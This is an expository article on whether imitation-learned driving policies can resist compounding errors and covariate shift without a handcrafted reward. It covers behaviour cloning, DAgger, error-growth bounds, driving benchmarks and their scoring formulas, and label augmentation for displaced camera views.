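# Can imitation learning for autonomous driving be made robust to its own compounding errors without a reward signal?

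## What goes wrong when a driving policy only imitates, and what counts as training without a reward?

In imitation learning, a machine learns a skill by copying recorded examples of it. For autonomous driving, the examples are logs of camera images, sometimes laser scans, the car's speed, and what the driver did at each moment. Engineers use these logs to train a policy, a function that maps what the car observes to an action (steering, throttle, brake) or to a planned trajectory for the next few seconds. The driver being copied, called the expert, can be a human, a rule-based planner or another trained policy.

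*Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) traces imitation learning for driving back to ALVINN, a neural network of the late 1980s that steered a vehicle from camera images. Imitation still appeals because it learns from examples of driving, so nobody has to define good driving. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, credit it with avoiding explicit reward engineering. However, a policy's small errors take the car into situations that are missing from the recorded driving, where it makes larger errors. One remedy is reinforcement learning on a driving score that engineers write by hand. Whether a policy can become robust without such a score depends partly on what "without" means, because a score can be removed from the training objective and still be used elsewhere in the pipeline.

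### Copying as supervised learning

Behaviour cloning is the plainest form of imitation: supervised learning of the expert's actions on the states the expert visited. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the task as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is one recorded observation, $y_i$ is what the expert did next, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalizes the difference between the policy's output and $y_i$. If the policy outputs waypoints, the penalty is typically a distance. If it outputs trajectory tokens, the way a language model outputs words, the penalty is cross-entropy, which is low when the policy gave the expert's token a high probability. The training program draws a batch of frames, compares the policy's output with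 the expert's, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats. No real or simulated car moves during training, and the policy's output on one frame has no effect on the next frame.

That last fact is the root of the problem. Write $d_E$ for the distribution of states the expert visited, $d_{\pi_\theta}$ for the distribution of states the policy reaches when it drives, and $\ell_\theta(s)$ for the size of its error in state $s$. Cloning minimises the left-hand quantity; the passenger depends on the right-hand one:

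$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_E}\big[\ell_\theta(s)\big]\qquad\text{versus}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_\theta}}\big[\ell_\theta(s)\big]$$

The gap between $d_E$ and $d_{\pi_\theta}$ is called covariate shift. $\theta$ appears twice in the right-hand expression, so changing the weights changes both the policy's errors and the states it visits. That expression can't be computed from the logs because they don't record what the expert would do in many of those states. The policy's output in a state the expert never visited has no effect on the training loss.

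### A drift of 20 centimetres

In an invented but not unusual example, a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) in a lane 3.5 metres wide. The car is 1.9 metres wide, so when centred it has 80 cm to spare on each side. The expert was a very steady driver, whose logs contain only frames within 10 cm of the lane centre. The cloned policy makes a slight error that leaves the car pointing half a degree to the right of the lane's direction, so it moves sideways at 15 × sin 0.5°, or 13 cm per second. After a second and a half it is 20 cm from the centre.

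The camera image now shows the right-hand marking closer than in any training frame. The correct action is to steer slightly left, then straighten the wheel, but no frame carries that label because the expert never had to recover. The most similar images in the logs show a centred car on a straight road, labelled "straight ahead", so a plausible output for the network is to hold the present heading. The car then keeps drifting, and its side crosses the marking about four and a half seconds later.

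In this mild version, the heading error stays constant. If the unfamiliar image leads to a worse steering command, the car turns further out, the next image is even less familiar, and the deviation accelerates. Compounding error is this growth of deviation over time, as each error leads to states where further errors are more likely. Theorists have derived bounds on how fast the deviation can grow. Yang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a minor lane-centring deviation accumulates until the vehicle leaves the drivable area.

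The training loss did not reveal this problem, because on the recorded frames the policy was off by only a fraction of a degree, which is a good result by ordinary regression standards. More hours from the same steady driver would shrink that error but would not supply the missing label. Real drivers do wander and correct themselves, so real logs contain some recoveries, though Yang and colleagues call them scarce. A gust of wind can also push the car off centre, as can the step that converts a planned trajectory into steering and throttle commands, which *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists as a separate source of error. Even a policy that copied the driver perfectly would then be in trouble if it had no training at 20 cm off centre.

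Lane position is the simplest case. A policy that hesitates for half a second at a merge also faces a gap in traffic that the expert never faced.

### What a cure has to supply

The control theory terms "open loop" and "closed loop" describe this mismatch. In open loop, the policy's outputs are compared with recordings. In closed loop, the car or simulator executes the outputs, which changes what the policy observes next. One run of a policy in closed loop is called a rollout. Both terms apply to training as well as testing. Bitzer (2025), in *Analyzing Closed loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*, describes open-loop training as predicting the next action from a recorded state, and closed-loop training as executing a whole sequence of actions through a model of how the scene moves. Behaviour cloning trains a policy in open loop, but the policy is then used in closed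 loop.

The car at 20 cm had no training data from that state and no target telling the policy what to do in it. Proposed fixes differ in where they get the data and the target. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* (Karkus, Igl and colleagues, 2025), a survey with mostly NVIDIA authors, sorts them by who generates the actions (the policy in its own rollouts, or the expert with perturbations added), what generates the environment's response (the real road, a simulator, or a learned world model that predicts what happens next), and the training objective (imitation, reinforcement learning, or both). Perturbed demonstrations put the car off centre artificially and keep the imitation objective. DAgger also keeps imitation, but it lets the policy act and has an expert label the states the policy reached. Learning from takeovers, when an expert or a human driver replaces the policy at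 the controls, also lets the policy act and keeps imitation, and the environment's response can come from the real road. Closed-loop supervised fine-tuning runs the policy in simulation and trains it on its own rollouts, with targets derived from recorded human trajectories. *RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method of this type, in which expert guidance biases the rollouts toward good behaviour and the rollouts then serve as demonstrations. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse trajectories, does not fit neatly into the survey's categories of objective, and Yang and colleagues put preference methods in a separate family. Reinforcement learning lets the policy act and replaces the expert's answer with a score.

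### Rewards and reinforcement learning

A reward is a number that rates a piece of driving, usually moment by moment. A handcrafted reward is one that engineers write themselves, such as one point per metre of progress, minus 100 for a collision and minus one for each second outside the lane. An imitation label gives the right action but doesn't measure how bad the alternatives are, while a reward rates the action the car took without showing a better one. The weights in a handcrafted reward are hard to choose. With the values above, 101 metres of extra progress outweigh a collision. If an engineer raises the collision penalty to prevent this, a car that hardly moves may score well.

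Reinforcement learning is trial and error on such a number. The policy drives, a program records the reward $r_t$ at each step $t$, and an update makes the actions that preceded high totals more likely. The goal is to maximise the expected sum $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\big]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually just under one, makes later rewards count for less. When the training rollouts come from the current policy, the expectation runs over the states that this policy reaches. The policy therefore also trains with the car at 20 cm, where it sometimes steers left and keeps earning reward, so the update makes steering left there more likely. This removes the covariate shift between training and driving, at least inside the simulator. The method needs a great many trials, some of which end in a crash, and a reward that measures what its author intended.

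### Three ways of having no handcrafted reward

Training is strictly reward-free when no numerical score of driving is used to compute the loss, build the teacher, label the data or select it. Training a policy to copy what a safety driver did after taking the wheel qualifies, as long as nobody used a score to choose which interventions to keep.

A reward is indirect when a score influences the teacher, the labels or the choice of data but is not part of the trained policy's own loss. That loss may be plain imitation, and a paper can accurately describe it that way.

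Some methods include a reward in the training loss but learn that reward from demonstrations or human judgements. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the expert's driving scores highest. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a second network to distinguish the policy's driving from the expert's, and rewards the policy when the two are hard to distinguish.

Training on an imitation loss still counts as training without a reward, even though the loss is also a number. It measures how far the policy is from what the expert did, not how well the policy drives. A policy that perfectly copied a terrible driver would have a perfect loss but would score badly on any measure of driving quality.

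The three axes of Karkus and colleagues do not determine which case a method belongs to, because a policy can have an imitation objective and a teacher that learned from a reward. One has to check each place in the pipeline where a score can enter.

A reward can obviously enter training through the policy's loss, but one that enters through the teacher is the easiest to overlook. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang et al., 2024) released a widely used set of simulated demonstrations with its benchmark, and the expert that drove them, Think2Drive, had itself learned by reinforcement learning. Even pure behaviour cloning on those data therefore uses a reward indirectly. Rule-based teachers have to be judged one at a time. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) extends one called PDM-Lite, a privileged expert, which means it can use simulator information that the trained policy lacks, such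 as exact positions. A rule such as "brake if the path is blocked" contains no score, but a planner that generates twenty candidate trajectories and drives the one with the highest rating is in effect using a handcrafted reward.

A reward can also enter training through preference labels. Two of the methods that Yang and colleagues review, DriveDPO and TakeAD, train on pairs of better and worse trajectories. DriveDPO ranks trajectories partly by rule-based safety scores, which are an indirect reward. TakeAD builds its pairs from expert takeovers and disengagements, so it has an indirect reward only if a score triggers the takeover or shaped the expert.

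Filtering out every rollout that ends in a collision amounts to applying a reward with two values. It is less clear whether choosing which recorded scenes to train on also applies a reward. Xu and colleagues summarise current practice in a formula that values a scenario by a weighted sum of its risk, the model's uncertainty about it and its distance from the existing training data. Uncertainty and distance don't measure how well the car drove, but risk may, if it is calculated from how close the recorded car came to hitting something.

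Finally, a team that saves many checkpoints during training usually has to choose one to publish, and a benchmark score is the natural way to choose. Selecting a checkpoint this way does not change any checkpoint's weights, so it does not add a reward to training. It does tune the published policy to the benchmark score, and this effect grows with the number of checkpoints compared.

### Where researchers test

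No single test bed covers the whole problem. Test beds differ mainly in whether the policy's actions affect the situations it faces next, and in whether other road users respond to it or repeat their recorded motion (log replay).

| Test bed | What the policy does | Do other road users react? | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive (in CARLA) | Drives 220 routes of about 150 m, five for each of 44 scenarios | Yes | Driving score, success rate |
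| Longest6 v2 (in CARLA) | Drives 36 routes of 1 to 2 km in six towns | Yes | Driving score, route completion |
| Fail2Drive (in CARLA) | Drives 100 pairs of routes, one ordinary and one altered | Yes | Driving score, success rate, and the gap within each pair |
| nuPlan | Plans in recorded city traffic, given as bounding boxes rather than images | Depends on the mode | Composite of safety, progress and comfort |
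| WOSAC | Moves all the road users in a scene for 8 seconds | Yes, since the tested model moves them | Statistical resemblance to recorded traffic |
| AlpaSim | Drives from rendered camera views of real places | Depends on the traffic component | Collisions, leaving the road, progress |
| NAVSIM | Outputs one 4-second trajectory from real sensor data | No | PDM Score |

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with synthetic towns. Its three benchmarks test different things. At 10 metres per second, a Bench2Drive route lasts about 15 seconds, enough for one manoeuvre such as a merge or an emergency stop, while a Longest6 v2 route lasts two and a half minutes. *BLUE* (2026) uses Longest6 v2 to evaluate sustained driving quality, but *PlanT 2.0* (2025) points out that its routes omit the newer and harder CARLA scenarios. *TransFuser* (2022) first selected these routes by taking the six longest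 available in each town. *CaRL* (2025) moved them to the current version of the simulator, where background traffic drives two to three times faster, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

Fail2Drive concerns a different shift from the one in the drifting car. It keeps the location and traffic of an ordinary route and changes one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The situation is unfamiliar because of this change, not because of the policy's own errors, so a policy that recovers from every drift could still fail to brake for the animal.

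nuPlan has an open-loop mode and closed-loop modes, which is probably why Wang and colleagues call it open-loop while Gerstenecker and colleagues credit it with closed-loop evaluation. In closed loop the other vehicles either replay their logs or follow a simple car-following rule. WOSAC, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, is a contest in simulating traffic: a high mark means that the simulated road users behave like the recorded ones, which is not quite the same as driving well. AlpaSim, which NVIDIA released in 2025 and used for a public challenge in 2026, according to the references of *Lao Siji* (2026), relies on neural reconstruction: it renders camera views from a 3D model learned from real driving recordings. It is modular, and the behaviour of the other cars depends on the traffic module in use.

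### What the scores measure

Displacement error is the standard open-loop measure. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the planned and recorded positions over the planning horizon, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end of that horizon. The car that drifts at 13 cm per second is about to leave its lane, but its FDE over four seconds is only 52 cm. A car that stays centred but drives 2 km/h slower than the human did has an FDE of 2.2 metres over the same period, about four times as large.

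The closed-loop benchmarks in CARLA use the driving score instead. For each route, Bench2Drive multiplies the percentage completed by a factor for every infraction, then averages over routes:

$$\text{DS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{RC}_i\prod_{j}p_{ij}$$

Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50, hitting a vehicle by 0.60, and running a red light by 0.70. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. The success rate, a stricter measure, is the share of routes that the car completes in time without a traffic violation.

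Two driving scores with the same name may not be comparable. In the standard Bench2Drive protocol, slow driving does not lower the score. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that a separate measure, Efficiency, compares the car's speed with nearby traffic at 20 points along the route. Wang and colleagues describe a second protocol in use that multiplies the score by 0.70 each time the car is too slow, so the same model scores lower. *SafeDrive* (2026) includes this factor in its description of the benchmark.

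CARLA's public leaderboard has meanwhile stopped multiplying penalties, for a reason that bears on rewards in general. When CARLA announced the change for March 2025, it reported that entrants had discovered they could score highest by stopping partway. They found this flaw by reading the formula, without training a network on it. Suppose a car hits one vehicle in every tenth of the route. Under the old formula, with a factor of 0.60 per collision, its score peaks at about 7 after two tenths and falls below 1 by the finish. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* instead divide the completed percentage by one plus the weighted number of infractions, with a weight of 0.70 for hitting a vehicle. The same car now scores about 8 after two tenths and 12.5 at the end, so finishing the route increases its score.

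NAVSIM lies between the open-loop and closed-loop tests. It takes a single planned trajectory, moves the car along it for four seconds while everyone else replays their log, and computes the PDM Score:

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. A serious failure of either makes the whole score zero. The rest of the score averages time to collision, comfort and progress. Only collisions the tested car is responsible for count as at-fault, which matters under log replay because a recorded vehicle cannot brake and may hit the back of a car that has properly stopped. Since the policy plans only once, it never has to act on a view that its own error produced, so compounding error like that in the drift example cannot appear.

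The PDM Score is also a handcrafted judgement of good driving, including its weights of 5, 2 and 5. Yang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for driving commonly uses the score directly as the reward. A high score is then no longer independent evidence that the car drives well, because the policy was trained to raise it.

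## How fast can small errors grow, and what would stop them?

Closed-loop benchmarks measure how badly a cloned policy drives, while learning theory explains how the damage grows with the length of a drive and which change in the data would limit it. The theory rests on assumptions about the expert, the policy and the task, and driving meets only some of them.

### Why the extra cost can grow with the square of the drive

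A drive consists of $T$ steps, with one decision at each. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, which here is 1 if the car is off course and 0 otherwise. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a drive under policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the expert. The cost is used only in the analysis, not to train the policy. The policy's error rate on the expert's states, $\varepsilon$, is the probability that it would choose a different action from the expert at a random step of an expert's drive.

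Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved in 2010 that

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

To see where the square comes from, let the expert drive while the policy computes its own action at every step without controlling the car. For simplicity, both choose one definite action in each state. They disagree at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon_t$, and the average of these probabilities is $\varepsilon$. As long as the two have agreed at every step so far, the policy would have produced the same drive, so trouble starts at the first disagreement. This falls on step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$. From there the car may be in a state that no training frame covers, so the proof assumes the worst, that all $T-t+1$ remaining steps cost 1. Adding up over the drive gives

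$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\ =\ T^2\varepsilon$$

The extra cost can grow as $T^2$ because the policy can make an error at any of $T$ steps, and each error can affect up to $T$ steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems in which the extra cost does grow this way, so a better bound needs further assumptions.

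### The sum for one minute

At 10 decisions a second, a minute of driving has $T=600$ steps. Suppose the chance of a slip is 0.1% per step and the car never recovers from one. It is still on course after $t$ steps with probability $0.999^t$, so the expected number of steps off course is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{600}\big(1-0.999^t\big)=600-\frac{0.999\,(1-0.999^{600})}{0.001}\approx 600-451=149$$

About 45% of drives contain a slip, and those drives spend 33 seconds off course on average. The general bound on expected time off course is higher, at $T^2\varepsilon=360$ steps, because it counts all 600 steps for every slip, however late, and keeps counting new slips after the car has already left its course.

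If the car instead gets back on course within 10 steps of each slip, the expected number of steps off course is at most 6, since the drive contains an average of 600 × 0.001 = 0.6 slips.

If the drive lasts two minutes instead of one, the car that can't recover spends about 502 steps off course, more than three times as many, while the car that recovers spends 12. Better copying helps the first car little. Halving its slip rate still leaves it off course for 82 of the 600 steps in a one-minute drive. To get down to 6 by accuracy alone, it would need a slip rate of about one in 30,000, thirty times lower than the original rate.

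More demonstrations may not even provide that accuracy where it matters. Ross and colleagues used a human player's laps to train a linear controller to steer a kart in a video game, and extra laps did not reduce the number of falls off the track. Most of the laps looked alike and contained no recoveries.

### What one wrong action costs if the expert takes over

The second case in the example has a different bound. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected cost of the rest of the drive if the car takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert drives from then on. A single wrong action adds $Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))$ to the expected cost, and $u$ is the largest such increase over all actions and all states the policy reaches. If the expert needs at most 10 steps to bring the car back, $u=10$. If the wrong action puts the car into a wall, the expert cannot recover, and $u$ is close to $T$. A task is recoverable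 when $u$ stays small however long the drive is.

Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be the policy's error rate on the states that it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_\pi$$

Their proof works like a relay. Let $J_t$ be the expected cost of a drive in which the policy makes the first $t$ decisions and the expert makes the rest. Then $J_0$ is the cost of the expert's own drive and $J_T$ is the cost of the policy's. The drives behind $J_{t-1}$ and $J_t$ differ in a single decision, the one at step $t$, after which the expert drives in both. That decision adds at most $u$, and only when the policy and the expert disagree, which happens with probability $\varepsilon_{\pi,t}$. So

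$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J_t-J_{t-1}\big)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}u\,\varepsilon_{\pi,t}=u\,T\,\varepsilon_\pi$$

With $u=10$ the bound is 10 × 600 × 0.001 = 6, as in the example. But the example used 0.1% for both error rates, and covariate shift can make $\varepsilon_\pi$ much higher than $\varepsilon$. Recoverability therefore isn't enough, because the expert's ability to bring the car back doesn't help a policy that hasn't learned how the expert does it.

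To make $\varepsilon_\pi$ small, DAgger has the expert label the states that the policy reached. After enough rounds of driving and labelling, at least one of the resulting policies is guaranteed to have an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy in the class on the states from all $N$ rounds. If no policy in the class can match the expert on those states, $\varepsilon_N$ stays high and the guarantee is weak.

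The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. This holds for the kart's linear controller but not for a deep network. The number of rounds in the theorem grows with $uT$, which is 6,000 in the example, even if every round supplies unlimited data. Far fewer can be enough in practice, since the kart stopped falling off its track after 15 rounds.

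### When plain cloning is enough

For more than a decade, the usual summary of this theory was that errors grow quadratically under cloning but only linearly when the learner can interact with an expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this contrast is weaker than it seems.

The argument starts from how errors are distributed across drives. Suppose two policies each disagree with the expert on 0.1% of steps. One scatters its disagreements at random, so 45% of its minute-long, 600-step drives contain at least one. The other disagrees on every step of one drive in a thousand and nowhere else. Even if any disagreement ruins the rest of a drive, the second policy ruins an average of only 0.001 × 600 = 0.6 steps per drive. The expected number of ruined steps depends on the probability that a drive contains any disagreement, which can be far lower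 than the per-step error rate multiplied by the number of steps, $T$.

Foster and colleagues bound that probability directly for policies trained with log loss, which is the cross-entropy penalty used for trajectory tokens. Summed over a drive, it measures how probable the policy considers the expert's whole sequence of actions. For a deterministic expert, minimising it on $n$ demonstrated drives gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

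$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\ \le\ 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies that training can choose from, $|\Pi|$ is its size, and $R$ is the largest possible total cost of a drive. With a cost of up to 1 per step, $R=T$, so the extra cost grows linearly with the length of the drive. They also construct problems in which no method does better than linear growth, even with an expert on call and a recoverable task.

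This result requires the expert to be a member of $\Pi$, a condition called realizability. Some setting of the network's weights must therefore reproduce the expert exactly from the policy's own observations. The result also requires that $\log|\Pi|$ not grow with $T$, which is reasonable when one network makes every decision, as in driving policies, and that the expert be deterministic. Human drivers are not, since the same person at the same junction sometimes goes and sometimes waits. For a random expert, the number of demonstrations needed again grows with $T^2$ in the worst case. It grows linearly with $T$ if no single action changes the expected total cost by more than a fixed amount, so harmless variation between human drivers does little damage.

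Realizability is the assumption that driving is most likely to break. If even the best policy in $\Pi$ disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ of steps, the guarantee for cloning that simply counts mismatches becomes

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\ \lesssim\ R\,T\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}+\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}\right)$$

and with $R=T$ the square is back. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second alone. Log loss avoids the extra factor of $T$ only if the best policy comes close to the expert's distribution over entire drives, which is a much stricter condition than being close at most steps.

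Foster and colleagues cloned an expert that makes a stick figure walk and found that the performance loss barely changed as the task grew from 50 to 500 steps. Their theorem predicts no growth in this case, because they scaled the reward so that its total did not increase with the number of steps. But they gave the imitator the same network architecture as the expert so that realizability would hold. In another experiment, a toy car that changed lanes on a grid to avoid obstacles did slightly worse on longer routes, which they attribute to the more complex expert that those routes required.

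They also describe a case in which interaction helps for a reason unrelated to $T$. The expert's first action is very hard to predict, but the correction after a wrong first action is easy to learn. Offline cloning has to learn the hard action, whereas DAgger can get it wrong and learn the correction. In driving, the hard action might be a human's exact path around a parked van, which depends on mood and habit, and the easy correction might be the return to the lane.

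### Steering angles never match exactly

The bounds so far count disagreements. That works for actions such as "brake" or "keep lane", but with continuous actions a network will disagree with the expert at practically every step, if only by steering 2.31 degrees instead of 2.30. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows this with a simple problem in which a learner sees $n$ error-free samples of a curve with limited slope. The learner can get within about $1/n$ of the curve on average, yet the expected rate of exact mismatches is 1. With $\varepsilon=1$, the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound for the one-minute drive is 360,000 bad steps, although the drive has only 600 steps. Foster and colleagues' theorem has the same limitation for a deterministic policy. A policy that outputs trajectory tokens can match the expert exactly, but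 rounding the trajectory to the nearest token leaves an error that may also compound.

For continuous actions, the question is whether the system shrinks or magnifies small differences. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even a stable system, in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, need not be safe from compounding errors. Working through a pair of systems from their proof with numbers shows why.

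Two quantities, $x$ and $y$, describe the state; $a_x$ and $a_y$ are the actions, and a prime marks the value at the next step. The learner doesn't know which of these systems it is in:

$$\text{System 1:}\quad x'=1.2x+0.3y+a_x,\qquad y'=-0.3x+0.6y+a_y$$

$$\text{System 2:}\quad x'=-0.95x+0.3y+a_x,\qquad y'=0.6y+a_y$$

With no action, both systems settle to zero. The expert uses $a_x=-1.2x-0.3y$ in system 1 and $a_x=0.95x-0.3y$ in system 2, and either one brings $x$ to zero in one step. Every demonstration starts at $x=0$, so $x$ stays at zero and the logs from the two systems are identical. The recorded actions all satisfy $a_x=-0.3y$, so the logs contain no information about how the expert would react to a nonzero $x$.

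A smooth policy that has copied this must respond to $x$ somehow, say with $a_x=kx-0.3y$. The next value of $x$ is then $(1.2+k)x$ in system 1 and $(-0.95+k)x$ in system 2. An error in $x$ dies away in system 1 only if $k$ is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in system 2 only if $k$ is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of $k$ works for both. The best compromise, $k=-0.125$, multiplies the size of the error by 1.075 at every step, which is more than a thousandfold in 100 steps. Doing nothing would have been safe, but copying the expert's response to $y$ removed the coupling that kept system 1 stable, and the logs did not show the expert's response to $x$.

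The full theorem adds a source of small initial errors and shows that the error in execution can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor of at least $1.05^T$, up to a constant, until the execution error reaches a ceiling. The rate of 5% per step comes from the theorem's construction, not from measurements of a vehicle. The theorem covers policies that are smooth, react only to the current state, and have random noise, if any, that is the same in every state, whatever algorithm produced them from the demonstrations. When the uncontrolled system is itself unstable, the factor can be $2^T$ for any type of policy.

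In simulations of the hard stable system, learned policies performed worse in execution as training went on, even though validation loss fell, and random actions did better than every learned policy. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, did better than ordinary cloning. Action chunking, where the policy executes several predicted actions before taking a new observation, avoided exponential error growth. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute this to the system settling by itself during each chunk. A car's position in its lane does not settle by itself, so the drifting car from the earlier example keeps moving sideways until somebody steers.

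Driving doesn't match either theorem exactly. An uncorrected heading error makes the offset grow in proportion to time, which is neither decay nor exponential growth. Exponential growth requires the policy to react wrongly, for instance by steering further away from the centre as the offset grows, and a steady driver's logs don't rule that out. The theorem for stable systems also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. Engineers know quite well how a car responds to steering, so they could in principle reject policies that make the steering unstable. They know much less about whether the driver behind will yield, and logs of an expert who always waits don't show this.

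The same paper also shows that plain behaviour cloning with a smooth policy avoids exponential error growth if the expert stabilises the system and the expert's recorded states are spread out enough around its usual path. Random disturbances during the demonstrations are one way to get that spread.

### How far the policy strays from the expert's states

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, express spread as a single number. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state and how often the expert does. The policy's error rate on its own states is then at most $C$ times its error rate on the expert's, so $\varepsilon_\pi\le C\varepsilon$. Putting this into the $uT\varepsilon_\pi$ bound, and keeping $T^2\varepsilon$ as the fallback, gives

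$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\min\big(T\,C\,u\,\varepsilon,\ T^2\varepsilon\big)$$

In the one-minute example with $u=10$, a ratio of 5 gives a bound of 30 steps. At a ratio of 60, the bound reaches 360 steps, and coverage no longer improves the guarantee.

Spencer and colleagues use this to separate three regimes of covariate shift. In the easy regime, the policy class contains the expert, and enough data drives $\varepsilon$ to zero, so nothing compounds. They found that the common benchmarks for imitation learning belong here, which is a reason not to read too much into cloning's success on them, including its success on the walking stick figure. In the "Goldilocks" regime, the policy can't represent the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state that the policy will reach, if only rarely, so $C$ is finite. For this regime, they propose running the policy in a simulator to see which states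 it visits, then using that to adjust the training loss on the existing demonstrations. Under their assumptions, this reduces the growth to linear without new labels. In the hard regime, the policy can't represent the expert and also reaches states that the expert never visited. $C$ is then infinite, and only further access to the expert avoids the quadratic growth.

Spencer and colleagues, most of whom worked at the self-driving company Aurora, speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in real applications. The steady driver from the drift example is a counterexample, because the cloned policy soon reaches states that don't appear in that driver's data. Data from a large fleet with many wandering drivers comes closer to the regime. But nobody can compute $C$ directly for camera images, so a team can't easily tell which regime it is in.

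Spencer and colleagues also describe a form of covariate shift that a low error rate can conceal. Suppose a policy receives its own previous action as an input, and a human driver switches between braking and accelerating once every hundred steps. Repeating the previous action is then right 99% of the time and wrong only when a switch is needed. Once such a policy brakes by mistake, that input leads it to keep braking, and the car may never start moving again. Other researchers had called this a causal error, in which the network treats an effect of driving as a cause. Spencer and colleagues reply that the network observes all the relevant variables in those experiments, and they attribute the failure to limited data or a limited policy class.

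The effect still appears in recent driving systems. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *DriveMLP* that Diffusion Planner, an imitation-based planner, loses nearly 10 points in closed loop when it is also given the car's own motion as input. The same kind of input helped their own policy, which they trained in closed loop.

### Which requirements driving can meet

Nearly every positive result includes training data that covers recovery states, either because the expert data spread widely enough or because states that the policy reached were labelled. Recent work by Canevaro and colleagues suggests that this coverage matters. They trained one small network in two ways and tested both versions on nuPlan with reacting traffic. Behaviour cloning scored 32.36, and closed-loop training scored 86.51. The difference overstates the effect of coverage alone, because the training signal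 changed too. Closed-loop training used reinforcement learning, with a reward for staying close to the recorded human trajectory and penalties for collisions and leaving the road, so it was not strictly reward-free. Other imitation planners, which use more elaborate networks, data augmentation and additional training objectives, score 77 to 83 on the same test.

How easily the expert can recover from an error varies during a drive. On an empty road, the expert can correct half a degree of heading error with a second or two of gentle steering, so $u$ is small. If the policy brakes too late behind a stopped lorry, even the expert may be unable to recover, and then $u$ is close to the number of steps remaining. Since $u$ is a maximum over the states the policy reaches, a few unrecoverable moments are enough to spoil the guarantee for the whole drive. Correction data can help with this only by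 keeping the policy away from such moments.

The policy must also be able to represent the expert's behavior from its own observations. A privileged teacher that brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van reacts to something the policy's cameras don't show. Two identical images then carry different labels, and a deterministic policy must get one of them wrong. This error belongs to $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ in Foster and colleagues' bound and to $\varepsilon_N$ in DAgger's, and it remains however many labels the teacher provides. Human experts cause a milder version of this problem when they act on a glance or a sound that the car didn't record.

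None of these requirements is a reward. Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bound holds even for a learner that knows the cost function, so offline reinforcement learning on the same demonstrations fails in the same way, because a score doesn't provide the expert's missing response to $x$. Foster and colleagues do construct a problem in which the learner needs far fewer drives if the expert reports how much worse each available action would be than if it gives only its own action. But the learner benefits only if it receives those numbers in states that it reached itself, not if they are attached to the expert's recorded drives.

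## How far can recorded demonstrations alone go?

A cloned policy needs training data from the states it will drift into, but a steady driver's logs contain few of them. Engineers can add such states to a fixed dataset by altering recorded frames or by disturbing the expert's driving during recording. The policy still trains in open loop, and the expert gives no further input after the recording ends.

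### Computing the label for a displaced car

Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau shifted and rotated ALVINN's recorded camera images in software to show how the road would look from slightly further left or right. In 2016, NVIDIA's DAVE-2 used real cameras to the left and right of the central one and shifted images to simulate other positions. The driver's recorded steering is wrong for a displaced view, so both systems computed a new steering label that would bring the car back to the driver's path.

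The computation takes a target point on that path, for example where the driver was two seconds later, and finds the arc that leads there. Put the displaced car at the origin, with $x$ pointing forward and $y$ to the left. With its wheels held at a fixed angle, the car follows a circle of radius $r$ centred on $(0,r)$. The target point lies on this circle if $x^2+(y-r)^2=r^2$, which gives the curvature

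$$\kappa=\frac{1}{r}=\frac{2y}{x^2+y^2}$$
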